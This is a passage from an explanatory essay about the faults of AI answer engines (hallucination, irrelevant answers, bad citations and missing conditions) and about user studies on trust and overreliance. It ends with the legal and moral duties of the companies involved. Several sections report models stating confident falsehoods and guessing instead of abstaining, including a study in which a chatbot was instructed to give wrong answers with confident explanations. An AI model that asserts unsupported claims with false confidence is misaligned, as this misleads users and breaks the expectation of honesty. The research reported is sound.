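Real errors often share a cause, so they are not independent. If the system retrieves another railway's rules by mistake, its refund threshold, deadline and exclusions may all be wrong, whereas if it retrieves Northline's current rules, they will probably all be right. In the extreme case, 5% of answers are wrong throughout and the rest are perfect, so an answer with 30 claims has only a 5% chance of containing an error. The average is still 1.5 wrong claims per answer, the same as if errors were independent, but they are all concentrated in that 5% of answers.

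Unsupported claims also seem to cluster in Google's AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims were unsupported. If each claim failed independently at that rate, about 78% of average-length overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The actual figure for all overviews was 58%, though variation in length probably explains part of the gap.

A developer therefore has to consider how useful each extra claim is. Suppose one traveller in five has a season ticket. The answer "A full refund" misleads 20 of every 100 travellers. If the system adds the season-ticket exclusion, and that claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the answer misleads an average of one in 100. The claim that Northline pays within 14 days might be just as likely to be wrong, but few travellers need it to decide what to do.

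Extra length doesn't ensure that the added claims are the ones readers need, as Venkit and colleagues found with Perplexity's long but one-sided answers.

### More passages and closer copying

Fetching more passages can supply a missing fact, such as the season-ticket rule, or a distraction, such as Northline's cancellation page. Liu and colleagues report that when a search returned related facts but no direct answer, the engines tended to combine those facts into a stilted reply. One query asked how many Grammys Beyoncé has without Destiny's Child, her former group. Search results for a question like this may give her career total or describe the group's first Grammy. Adding a page that lists the group's awards might have let the system work out the answer, but another article about Beyoncé's career would only have added more distracting facts.

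The number of passages therefore matters less than whether the system can detect what is still missing. A system that always fetches 20 passages will fetch too many for the refund threshold and perhaps too few for a disputed historical question.

A system's claims are easier to support when they stay close to the wording of the passages it retrieved. Liu and colleagues scored the overlap between the engines' statements and their supporting passages from 0 to 100. Bing Chat scored highest, at 44.1, and Perplexity lowest, at 22.3. Engines that copied more also tended to have more accurate citations, with a correlation of 0.80, but the answers from Bing Chat, which copied the most, seemed the least useful.

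This conflict may be smaller than it looks. The four engines' average usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points out of 5, and annotators rated how helpful an answer seemed rather than how much it helped. When the results are grouped by type of question instead of by engine, citation precision and usefulness rise together. They were 76.1% and 4.59 for Google queries with a long answer on Wikipedia, and 72.3% and 4.43 for the other types of question. Copying seems to make answers less useful mainly when no page answers the question directly.

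Staying close to the sources can also make an answer less accurate. Venkit and colleagues cite ClashEval, an earlier study in which models adopted incorrect retrieved content over their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time. If a system follows the old forum post, it will tell the traveller that refunds start at 120 minutes and cite the post accurately. If it overrides the post from memory, it might give the right threshold, but its citation would no longer support the claim.

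### Which conflicts can disappear

Better confidence estimates reduce the trade-off between errors and abstentions. With perfect estimates, a model would decline only the questions it was going to get wrong. Google's Gemini came closer to this between versions 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. On an early 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 40% to about 22%, while its accuracy fell by only one point.

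More factual knowledge can also improve a model's results on both measures. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, based on its net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). Fable 5.1 got 67% right and 24% wrong on the previous version of the test. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference between these figures.

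Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that required search, and 35% fewer on questions answered from memory. This shows that a model can improve at search without getting worse at recall. It is weaker evidence about whether fixing one of the four faults worsens another, because both results measure factual accuracy and the company tested its own model on its own benchmark.

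Better systems can remove other conflicts too. A stronger model can ignore a distracting passage or restate a source accurately without copying it. For example, the fix Hirsch and colleagues tried on research agents improved citation recall without making the reports worse.

Some conflicts will remain however good the model is. If Northline hasn't decided whether to pay refunds for next week's strike, no search can find the answer, and the system has to guess or decline. Readers also have limited time. A complete list of exclusions would cover every traveller, but someone reading it on a platform might miss the one that applied to them. A clarifying question would shorten the list, but the traveller would have to answer it first.

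Even the strongest models still trade one of these faults for another. In Artificial Analysis's current results, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers to 4% of the questions they didn't answer correctly. That is at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But neither version was in the top three for net score, where third place was 64. So neither can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly, compared with Fable 5.2's 79%.

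### What a single score hides

When a score combines right and wrong answers, which model ranks higher can depend on how heavily the score penalizes errors, even though the models' answers stay the same. The net score subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, which puts Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 level at about 43. If only right answers counted, Fable 5.1 would lead by 67 to 65. If each wrong answer cancelled three right ones, Fable 5 would lead, with about −1 to Fable 5.1's −4.

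The penalty for wrong answers can also produce odd rankings. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model which declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models in 2025. Ranking models by hallucination rate alone has a similar problem. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third on the current list with a rate of 8%. A low rate is useful if the model passes difficult questions to a search tool, but it doesn't show that the model knows much.

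Broader scores make a rise in hallucination harder to see. According to Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that index and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%, so a one-point gain in accuracy would offset a two-point rise in the hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. A buyer who saw only the higher score would not know that Opus 5 guesses more often.

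For an answer engine, a single score would also have to assign weights to irrelevance, missing citations and omissions. Oumi found that AI Overviews became more accurate while their links supported fewer of the correct answers. An average of the two measures could have shown little change, whereas separate scores show that the answers became better for readers who never open the links but harder to check for those who do.

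### A drug dose, a news event and a film

The right balance depends on how much an error, an omission or a missing answer would harm the person asking. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that decisions about deployed products should take into account the serious harm a wrong answer can do in medicine or law, and that ordinary benchmarks don't measure this harm. The same model may therefore need different settings for different questions.

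If a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a child, a wrong dose could cause harm, and so could a dose that is right only for an older or heavier child. An incomplete answer that omits the age or weight is therefore nearly as dangerous as a false one. The system should link to an official source and state the age or weight the dose applies to, even if this makes the answer longer. If it can't find a reliable source, it should decline to answer and direct the parent to a pharmacist.

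That much caution would make an answer about breaking news almost useless. Someone asking about a nearby explosion needs to know what is known now, and certainty could take days. A short reply such as "Police said at 3 pm that two people were hurt" is useful even if the number later changes. Attribution matters especially here, because readers need the time and source to judge how far to trust the claim. Fetching several reports is also worth the risk of distraction, since early accounts often disagree.

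Someone who wants a film for the evening can tolerate a bad guess. There is no single right answer, so declining to answer would be pointless, and the most likely fault is irrelevance, such as recommending a three-hour drama to someone who wanted something light. A list of five films doesn't need a citation for each, but the films do have to exist. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly argues that attempts that might fail can be useful in tasks like coding, whereas invented facts never are.

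The subject of a question only roughly indicates how much an error would matter. A novelist may ask about a lethal dose only for a plot, and a parent may need a film's age rating to be right. When the wording doesn't reveal the purpose, the system can vary its caution within a single answer, suggesting films freely but checking the age rating before stating it.

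## Which faults users notice, and how answers change what they believe

A fault does less damage if the reader notices it and looks further. Readers can see some faults in the answer itself, but they will notice others only if they open a link or already know the subject. The table sorts some faulty replies to the Northline traveller by what it would take to notice the problem.

| Fault | Reply | What would reveal it |
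|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "A full refund and a £20 voucher" | Reading Northline's rules, since the voucher sounds as plausible as the refund |
| Reply to a different question | "Northline takes claims on an online form" | Rereading the question |
| Reply that doesn't fit the traveller | "Passengers get half their fare back", from another country's law | Knowing which country the rule comes from |
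| No citation | "A full refund", with no link | A glance |
| Link to the wrong page | "A full refund", with a link to the page on cancellations | Opening the link and reading the page |
| Missing condition | "A full refund" | Knowing that season tickets don't qualify |
| Missing viewpoint | Only praise, when the traveller asked if the policy is fair | Realising that some passengers probably object |

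By this reasoning, people should notice a missing link, a reply to the wrong question and a one-sided answer, but overlook most other faults. The main experiments cover false claims, citations and viewpoints, but not irrelevant answers, so the expectation that people notice those is based on common sense.

### Planted errors and missing viewpoints

Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, wrote a correct answer and a false one to each of ten questions and paid US crowd workers to rate them. They showed the correct answers with a valid source or none, and the false answers with an invalid source or none. One question was where to combine hiking with Malbec wine. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina. The false one recommended Penedès in Spain, which doesn't produce Malbec, and its source linked to a real page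 about wine tours there.

The 96 workers gave 960 ratings on four-point scales, and most were high whichever version they saw. The source did not significantly affect how accurate they thought an answer was (p = 0.66) or how confident they felt in it (p = 0.76).

The paper reports that planted false claims had no significant effect, but its table gives p = 0.014 for their effect on accuracy ratings, below the paper's threshold of 0.05. The table lists no effect size, and the false claims didn't significantly change confidence or satisfaction. Their effect also varied by question, so workers may have caught a few and missed most.

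Another ten questions were open-ended, such as how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy. Each had three versions of the answer. One covered several viewpoints equally, one mentioned several but developed only one, and one gave a single viewpoint. The 27 workers in this study did notice the difference. Leaving out viewpoints had a medium effect on their ratings of the answer's diversity and a small effect on their ratings of its balance and on their satisfaction. (On the paper's scale, a medium effect accounts for 6–14% of the variation in ratings and a small one for 1–6%.)

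The analysis links these effects to missing viewpoints and finds no effect from unequal space alone, though the design couldn't fully separate the two. If that is right, a token mention of the other side could make a lopsided answer look fair. The main result fits the complaints about missing viewpoints that Venkit and colleagues heard in interviews.

Workers who noticed a fault often didn't give a low satisfaction rating. In the study of false claims, 156 comments mentioned missing or incomplete information, but only 60 of them came with a low rating. About half of the answers had no source, yet only 21 comments mentioned this, and four of those came with a low rating. By contrast, 178 of the 185 comments that praised qualities such as fluency, coherence or detail came with a high rating.

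Łajewska and colleagues deliberately made the errors isolated and easy to detect, so people presumably miss more errors in real answers. On the other hand, the workers hadn't asked the questions and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Workers who knew a topic better were no better at telling the versions apart.

People probably notice some kinds of incomplete answers more easily than others. Most adults can guess that there is more than one opinion of Nixon, even if they can't name the others. But a missing condition, such as the season-ticket exclusion, is probably about as hard to notice as a false claim, because in both cases the reader has to know the fact already.

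### Links raise trust, even bad ones

In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on nine subjects, including gun control and vaccine schedules (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). The text on each subject was the same for everyone, and only the presentation varied. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

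Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points. An effect this small would be hard to detect in a study with only 960 ratings, which may be why Łajewska and colleagues found none. For seven of the subjects, Li and Aral also prepared a second version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in this version was only 0.02 points lower, which was not statistically significant. Participants spent about six seconds longer on a task when the answer had links, but the researchers found no sign that participants noticed the bad ones. Since only one link in an answer was bad, someone who opened a different one would have found nothing wrong.

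The study also found that people trusted AI results less than ordinary search results, but this finding is weak. The gap in trust was 0.04 points and did not hold in one of the study's robustness tests. Participants were more clearly reluctant to share the AI version with a friend (a gap of 0.14). The "ordinary" result was the same AI-written text in the format of a Google excerpt, with a statement that AI had not created it. The comparison therefore measures how people react to the AI label, not how much they would trust a page of links.

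In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. Some groups saw links that a search engine had found for that answer, and others saw links chosen at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single link seems to account for most of the increase in trust.

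Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations, after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones, but about 0.13 points higher than those with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their main analysis doesn't test whether the 0.13-point difference could be chance. The safer conclusion is that people trusted answers with irrelevant citations less than answers with relevant ones, but no less than answers without citations.

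Participants could see a link's address by holding the mouse over it. They did this for about 10% of the answers that had citations, and they tended to trust those answers less. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or people may be more likely to check an answer they already doubt. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation. Participants who had checked a random citation also didn't trust the chatbot's next few answers any less, though they probably would have if they had realised that the link was irrelevant.

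### Following wrong advice

Overreliance means acting on an answer with more trust than its reliability warrants. Trust ratings measure it indirectly, because people don't always act on their opinion of an answer. Other experiments measure it more directly by asking participants to answer a question themselves after seeing the AI's answer.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 participants. Each person tried to solve seven reasoning puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

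In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, participants solved 71.0% of the puzzles it answered correctly and 31.5% of those it answered incorrectly. They consulted it on roughly half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

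Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer without thinking it through. The phrase makes the behaviour sound more foolish than it was. Averaged over good and bad advice, participants with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, which is more than they solved alone. If p is the share of puzzles on which the advice is right, and people keep following it at the same rate, the chatbot is worth having when

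71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8

This holds when p is above about 36%, so even a tool that was right only 40% of the time would have helped these participants on average. They weren't wrong to use the tool, although they were bad at telling which advice to reject.

This defence does not apply to five experiments on film trivia, because the advice was almost always wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first four experiments, some could also ask a chatbot for advice.

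When no money was at stake, participants without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. Those with AI declined between 1% and 6%. They answered more questions but got fewer right, 9.2% compared with 27.5%. Some of them must have accepted the chatbot's wrong answer when they knew the correct one or could have worked it out. Average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it in the one experiment that measured it.

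In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like Google's AI Overviews. The share of questions that participants declined fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

These results strengthen the case for abstention, because guessing also seems to stop users from recognising that they don't know the answer. A traveller who has no idea what Northline pays will probably look it up, but may feel no need to after reading "Nothing. Refunds start at 120 minutes."

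### How far this applies to ordinary searching

Someone solving a logic puzzle isn't looking for information and has no sources to open or compare. The puzzles are also designed to make a particular wrong answer attractive, so some participants who "followed" the chatbot would have given that answer anyway. The 80% figure therefore overstates how often the chatbot changed someone's mind, and the fall in accuracy is better evidence of its influence. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild".

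The film experiments used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore doesn't show what happens to someone who uses a good search tool. Participants may also have brought habits from everyday tools that are usually right, and six questions without feedback gave them little chance to learn that this one was different. Marcoccia and colleagues say they haven't tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually correct.

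These experiments establish that people find it hard to recognise a wrong answer from the answer alone. They can't show how often wrong answers mislead people in practice, because that also depends on how often the tool is wrong, whether the person checks, and whether the belief affects anything they do.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a setting closer to ordinary searching. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. Participants could use the web or another AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

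Some participants accepted wrong answers that they could have checked. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer because they assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never saw a reason to check. Half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm, friendly style, and they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than the other half did with theirs.

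Even this experiment made the chatbot wrong far more often than most people would expect from a current product. Someone who never checks a tool that is right 95% of the time will still do well on most questions. But never checking is dangerous for the few questions where an error has serious consequences, and checking every answer wastes most of the time the tool saves.

### Opinions and selective exposure

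People often look for information that agrees with what they already believe, a tendency called selective exposure, and conversational tools may strengthen it. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found that people asked more questions that leaned towards their own view when they used conversational search powered by a language model than when they used ordinary web search. The bias grew when the researchers gave the model an opinion that matched the user's.

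One possible reason is that people type keywords into a search engine but ask a chatbot whole questions, which have more room for an opinion. Someone who would search for the neutral "Northline refunds" might ask a chatbot "Why is Northline so mean about refunds?" The model may then give an answer that fits the opinion in the question, as with the debate questions about zoos.

Ding and colleagues offer some evidence that people find such answers convincing. Their participants chose their own questions and rated answers to political questions 0.31 points higher than other answers. After reading the questions and answers, the researchers suggested that people had worded their political questions to match their existing views and then trusted answers that agreed with them. They didn't test this explanation, and the higher ratings could have other causes, such as the kinds of political facts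 people asked about.

This complicates the finding that people notice missing viewpoints. Łajewska and colleagues asked workers to judge the diversity and balance of answers to someone else's questions. A person who asks why their own opinion is right has much less reason to look for missing viewpoints.

Marcoccia and colleagues cite several recent experiments in which language models were highly persuasive, sometimes even when conveying misinformation. If the model's task was to argue for a position, as is common in persuasion research, these experiments are a poor guide to how an ordinary search affects someone's opinions. A search tool that repeats a user's view is more likely to entrench it than to change it, and a study that measures only changes of opinion would miss that effect.

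Ordinary search can mislead people too. In their review, Yazan and colleagues describe five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching the web to check whether news articles were true made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. The review also mentions a study in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at spotting its inaccuracies. Search and conversation can both reinforce false beliefs, but there is still little evidence that conversation is a particular problem. The study of political knowledge that found equal learning from a chatbot and from searching is some evidence against this, though learning facts and changing opinions are different outcomes.

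### What helps people catch errors

**Rewards and feedback.** In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, this raised the share who rejected its wrong advice from 20% to 42%. It also made them slightly more likely to accept its correct advice, so they were judging the advice more selectively and not just trusting it less.

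The improvement is less impressive when compared with how well people did alone. For the comparison below, each participant worked on one puzzle without access to the chatbot.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Accuracy rose in both rows, but more when the chatbot was unavailable. Bad advice therefore lowered accuracy more among motivated participants than among the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the feedback, because the same people received both.

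Payment alone had less effect in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and left the total unchanged for "I don't know". When they repeated this rule before every question, participants asked for AI advice 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 and declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%.

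In the experiment with automatic answers, where money was at stake, participants who saw the advice did worse than those who didn't. They got 14% of the questions right and declined to answer 7%, so they got about 79% wrong and lost roughly 6.5 cents a question. Those who didn't see the advice got 27% right, declined to answer 39% and roughly broke even.

A likely explanation is that a penalty makes people cautious only if they already have doubts. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, people can expect to gain by answering whenever they are more than 50% confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with AI advice and money at stake reported an average of 73.5, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. Raising the stakes does little to correct a mistaken estimate, but feedback can show people that they are wrong.

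In ordinary use, people get little feedback on whether an answer was right. The traveller may learn only weeks later, when Northline rejects the claim, that a season ticket doesn't qualify. If the traveller was wrongly told that no refund was available, they may never find out. Someone who reads a false statement about history will probably never learn that it was false.

**Marking uncertain claims.** Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange highlighting than with both colours. If the two versions were about equally common, the orange-only version would account for nearly all of the loss, although the paper reports a loss from both.

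Less trust isn't necessarily better. If the orange claims were doubtful, trusting them less was reasonable, but the participants rated each answer as a whole, so the study can't show whether they doubted the right sentences. They spent about five seconds less on each task when an answer had highlighting. Perhaps the colours helped them find the weak points faster, or perhaps the participants simply dismissed the answer. Li and Aral cite earlier work in which highlighting helped programmers find faulty code and warned shoppers about misleading information.

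In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt in its answers to medical questions. When the answer began with a first-person phrase like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. According to Yazan and colleagues, participants with AI in this study were still less accurate overall than those without it.

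Both methods depend on systems expressing doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong, and not about the rest. If a system put "I'm not sure" in front of every answer, readers would have no reason to treat one differently from another. By contrast, most of the wrong answers from the open models that Sadi and colleagues tested contained no sign of doubt.

**Explanations.** An explanation can make an error more convincing. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents: the full source text, selected passages from it, and an explanation written by a language model. The explanations let people work quickly but made them less likely to detect the tool's errors. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that this problem was worse for complex answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, a general explanation of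 how AI search works had no effect on average trust.

The difference may be that a passage is evidence from outside the model, while the model writes the explanation itself. If the system has added a £20 voucher to its answer, it can also write a plausible reason for the voucher. A user who reads Northline's own paragraph on refunds would see that it doesn't mention one.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for Google and the Ad Council. Most respondents knew that AI makes mistakes, and many said they check its output, for example against other online sources.

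This is consistent with the low rate of checking in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where 42% of the people who saw citations looked at one at least once, although they looked at the citations for only about 10% of the answers. People who check only occasionally can still truthfully say that they check.

Checking an answer does not always work. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI tool tended to give more accurate answers, while those who used traditional web search did not. The participants chose how to check, so the result may reflect who they were or which questions they found hard. Two AI tools can also share an error if both rely on one old forum post.

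*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" might make people more sceptical without leading them to check anything or change what they do. The people in the survey would learn little from it because they already knew this. It might also have no effect on Yazan and colleagues' participants who never checked, since their habits depended more on their general attitude than on any particular answer.

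A reminder about one specific statement, such as advice to check Northline's exclusions, is more likely to work than a general warning because it tells the reader what to look for. Researchers could test this by randomly adding one or the other to the same answer, then counting how many season-ticket holders in each group discover that they can't claim.

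## What is owed to the person who asks

A traveller can lose a refund because of a wrong answer without anyone having wronged them. Whether the company behind the answer engine is to blame depends on what it owed the traveller. The main argument that it owed something runs as follows:

1. The company invites people to rely on its tool's answers.
2. People can't detect some faults in those answers without redoing the search.
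3. The company can foresee those faults and reduce them at a reasonable cost.
4. Anyone who invites reliance under these conditions owes reasonable care to the people who rely.
5. So the company owes its users reasonable care over the answers.

Reasonable care is less than a guarantee, since a careful doctor can still misdiagnose a patient. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for when someone ought to take a precaution:

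B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one traveller in five has a season ticket, and each would waste 15 minutes on a hopeless claim if the answer left out the exclusion. The expected loss is 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes per traveller, while reading "not for season tickets" takes a second or two, so by this test the company should include it. But the formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them, and the people an answer harms are often not the people whose time it saves.

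### Testing the premises

A company can invite people to rely on its product through design as well as advertising. Google puts AI Overviews above the links, and users can't turn them off. Companies also warn that answers may be wrong, so the invitation is mixed. But these tools save time only if people rely on their answers. In a Munich court in 2026, Google argued that people know not to trust AI text blindly. The judges replied that overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link (LG München I (2026)).

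Answers from the same product also vary in how strongly they invite the person to rely on them. "I found only an old forum post, which says 120 minutes" invites much less reliance than "Refunds start at 120 minutes."

The premise about detection is true of only some faults. A missing link is obvious, but the traveller has to repeat much of the search to find a missing exclusion or a newer page that contradicts the cited one.

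Companies could foresee that their tools would make mistakes. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), written mostly by researchers at Google's DeepMind, warned that even advanced models give correct information in some circumstances but not in others. Every notice that "AI can make mistakes" is further evidence that the company expects them. Some fixes also take little effort, such as testing links before showing them.

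Expecting errors in general is different from foreseeing a particular one, though. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the US state of Georgia, the plaintiff argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the court's answer that this would amount to strict liability, meaning that OpenAI would be liable however careful it had been. The plaintiff had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. To show a lack of care, a critic needs to name a precaution that the company could have taken but didn't.

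That is easier once somebody has reported the error. In the Munich case, two publishers told Google by letter, email and online form that an overview about them was false. The court found that Google could have checked the overview against its source pages without contacting anyone, but had not done so even after the complaints.

The moral principle in the fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a similar principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that we must take due care not to give others reasonable but false expectations about what we will do when they could lose significantly by relying on those expectations. The argument about answer engines extends this from a speaker's own conduct to facts about the world, such as a railway's refund rules. One might object that listeners can look up facts for themselves but can't look up a speaker's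 intentions. The argument needs the premise about detection to answer this objection, because the two cases become more alike as faults become harder to find.

The House of Lords recognised a related duty in the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). It held that someone who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to the person relying on it. A bank had carelessly vouched for a customer's finances, and an advertising agency lost money by relying on the reference. The bank still won because it had given the reference "without responsibility".

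American courts have been reluctant to impose such a duty on publishers. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cites a long line of cases that reject liability for negligent misstatements in publications. It also cites one scholar's explanation that there is no general duty to strangers to publish accurate information. In one of those cases, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide to decide what to eat. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book.

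The comparison with a book publisher is imperfect because Putnam sold readers a text that other people had written, while an answer engine composes a reply to one person's question. The *Winter* court also distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. An answer to "Can I eat this mushroom?" resembles both the guide and the charts in some ways. Some courts have also imposed liability for negligent misrepresentation, at least about objective, verifiable facts.

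A company may have a moral duty even where it has no legal one. Courts limit liability for speech partly because the threat of lawsuits could stop people from publishing useful things. That is a reason to be careful about awarding damages, but it doesn't settle whether a company should have prevented an error when it easily could have.

### What care requires for each fault

The precautions differ because the faults arise at different steps and depend on different information.

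| Fault | What reasonable care involves | What it doesn't require |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Comparing claims with the retrieved pages, and abstaining when nothing supports an answer | Catching an error in Northline's own published rules |
| Irrelevant answer | Answering the question asked, and naming the country or type of ticket assumed | Guessing facts that nothing in the question suggests |
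| Missing attribution | Testing that links open and that the pages support the claims | A link for every word of a recommendation or a greeting |
| Incomplete answer | Including a condition if many of the people asking would lose something important without it | Reciting every exception in the rules |

The duty is clearest for citations, because software can open a link and compare the page with the sentence that cites it. Citations also affect how much a company can expect of its users. A company that gives the traveller a dead link, or a link to the cancellations page, can't fairly blame the traveller for not checking.

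Omissions require more judgement, because the company has to consider who is likely to be asking. A Frankfurt court heard such a dispute in September 2025, when plastic surgeons objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. The court refused an injunction because the text was "ultimately not false" when read in full, though it accepted that Google could be liable for an incorrect overview (PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*). Reading an answer as a whole can also count against the company, for example if a season-ticket holder were told only "A full refund".

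### Trusting a speaker with no beliefs

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for what we learn by taking other people's word for it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that telling someone a fact is more than supplying evidence for it, because the speaker also assures them that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Someone whose friend breaks a promise can feel betrayed, while someone whose shelf collapses is just disappointed.

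On these accounts a language model can't give testimony, because it can't take responsibility for anything. Treating the model as an instrument doesn't free the company of responsibility to the traveller, because people who make and sell instruments, such as thermometers, have duties too.

Other philosophers have looked for a middle position. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call the output of such machines "quasi-testimony", which can inform people although no morally responsible speaker produced it. Philip Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) suggests treating it as proxy speech, for which law or convention makes somebody else responsible. Nickel's idea fits a commercial answer engine fairly well. Google doesn't read each overview before a user sees it, so it can't sincerely vouch for every sentence, but it can vouch for the procedure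 that produced them, for example by promising that software has compared each sentence with its source.

### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for these errors because it suggests that the model usually perceives the world correctly and sometimes misperceives it. They prefer "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people say when they don't care whether it is true. Frankfurt distinguished this from lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it.

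Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which shows only this lack of concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves trying to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to write convincing text. Whether it also produces the hard kind depends on whether a model can have intentions. Their criticism applies to true answers too, since a model that guesses "60 minutes" and happens to be right has shown no more concern for the truth than one that wrongly guesses "120".

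Sarah Fisher replied the same year in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential*. Fisher agrees that a model can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that models with suitable guardrails need not do this. Whether a model bullshits therefore depends on how the particular system works.

Fisher's reply seems right for answer engines. A system that checks each claim against the retrieved pages, and abstains when they don't support it, is no longer indifferent in the relevant sense, though it has no more beliefs than before. That check would still accept the 120-minute figure from the old forum post. A company that never tested whether its tool used current rules over old posts would itself be showing some indifference, and the company, unlike the model, can be at fault for that.

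### Careless speech

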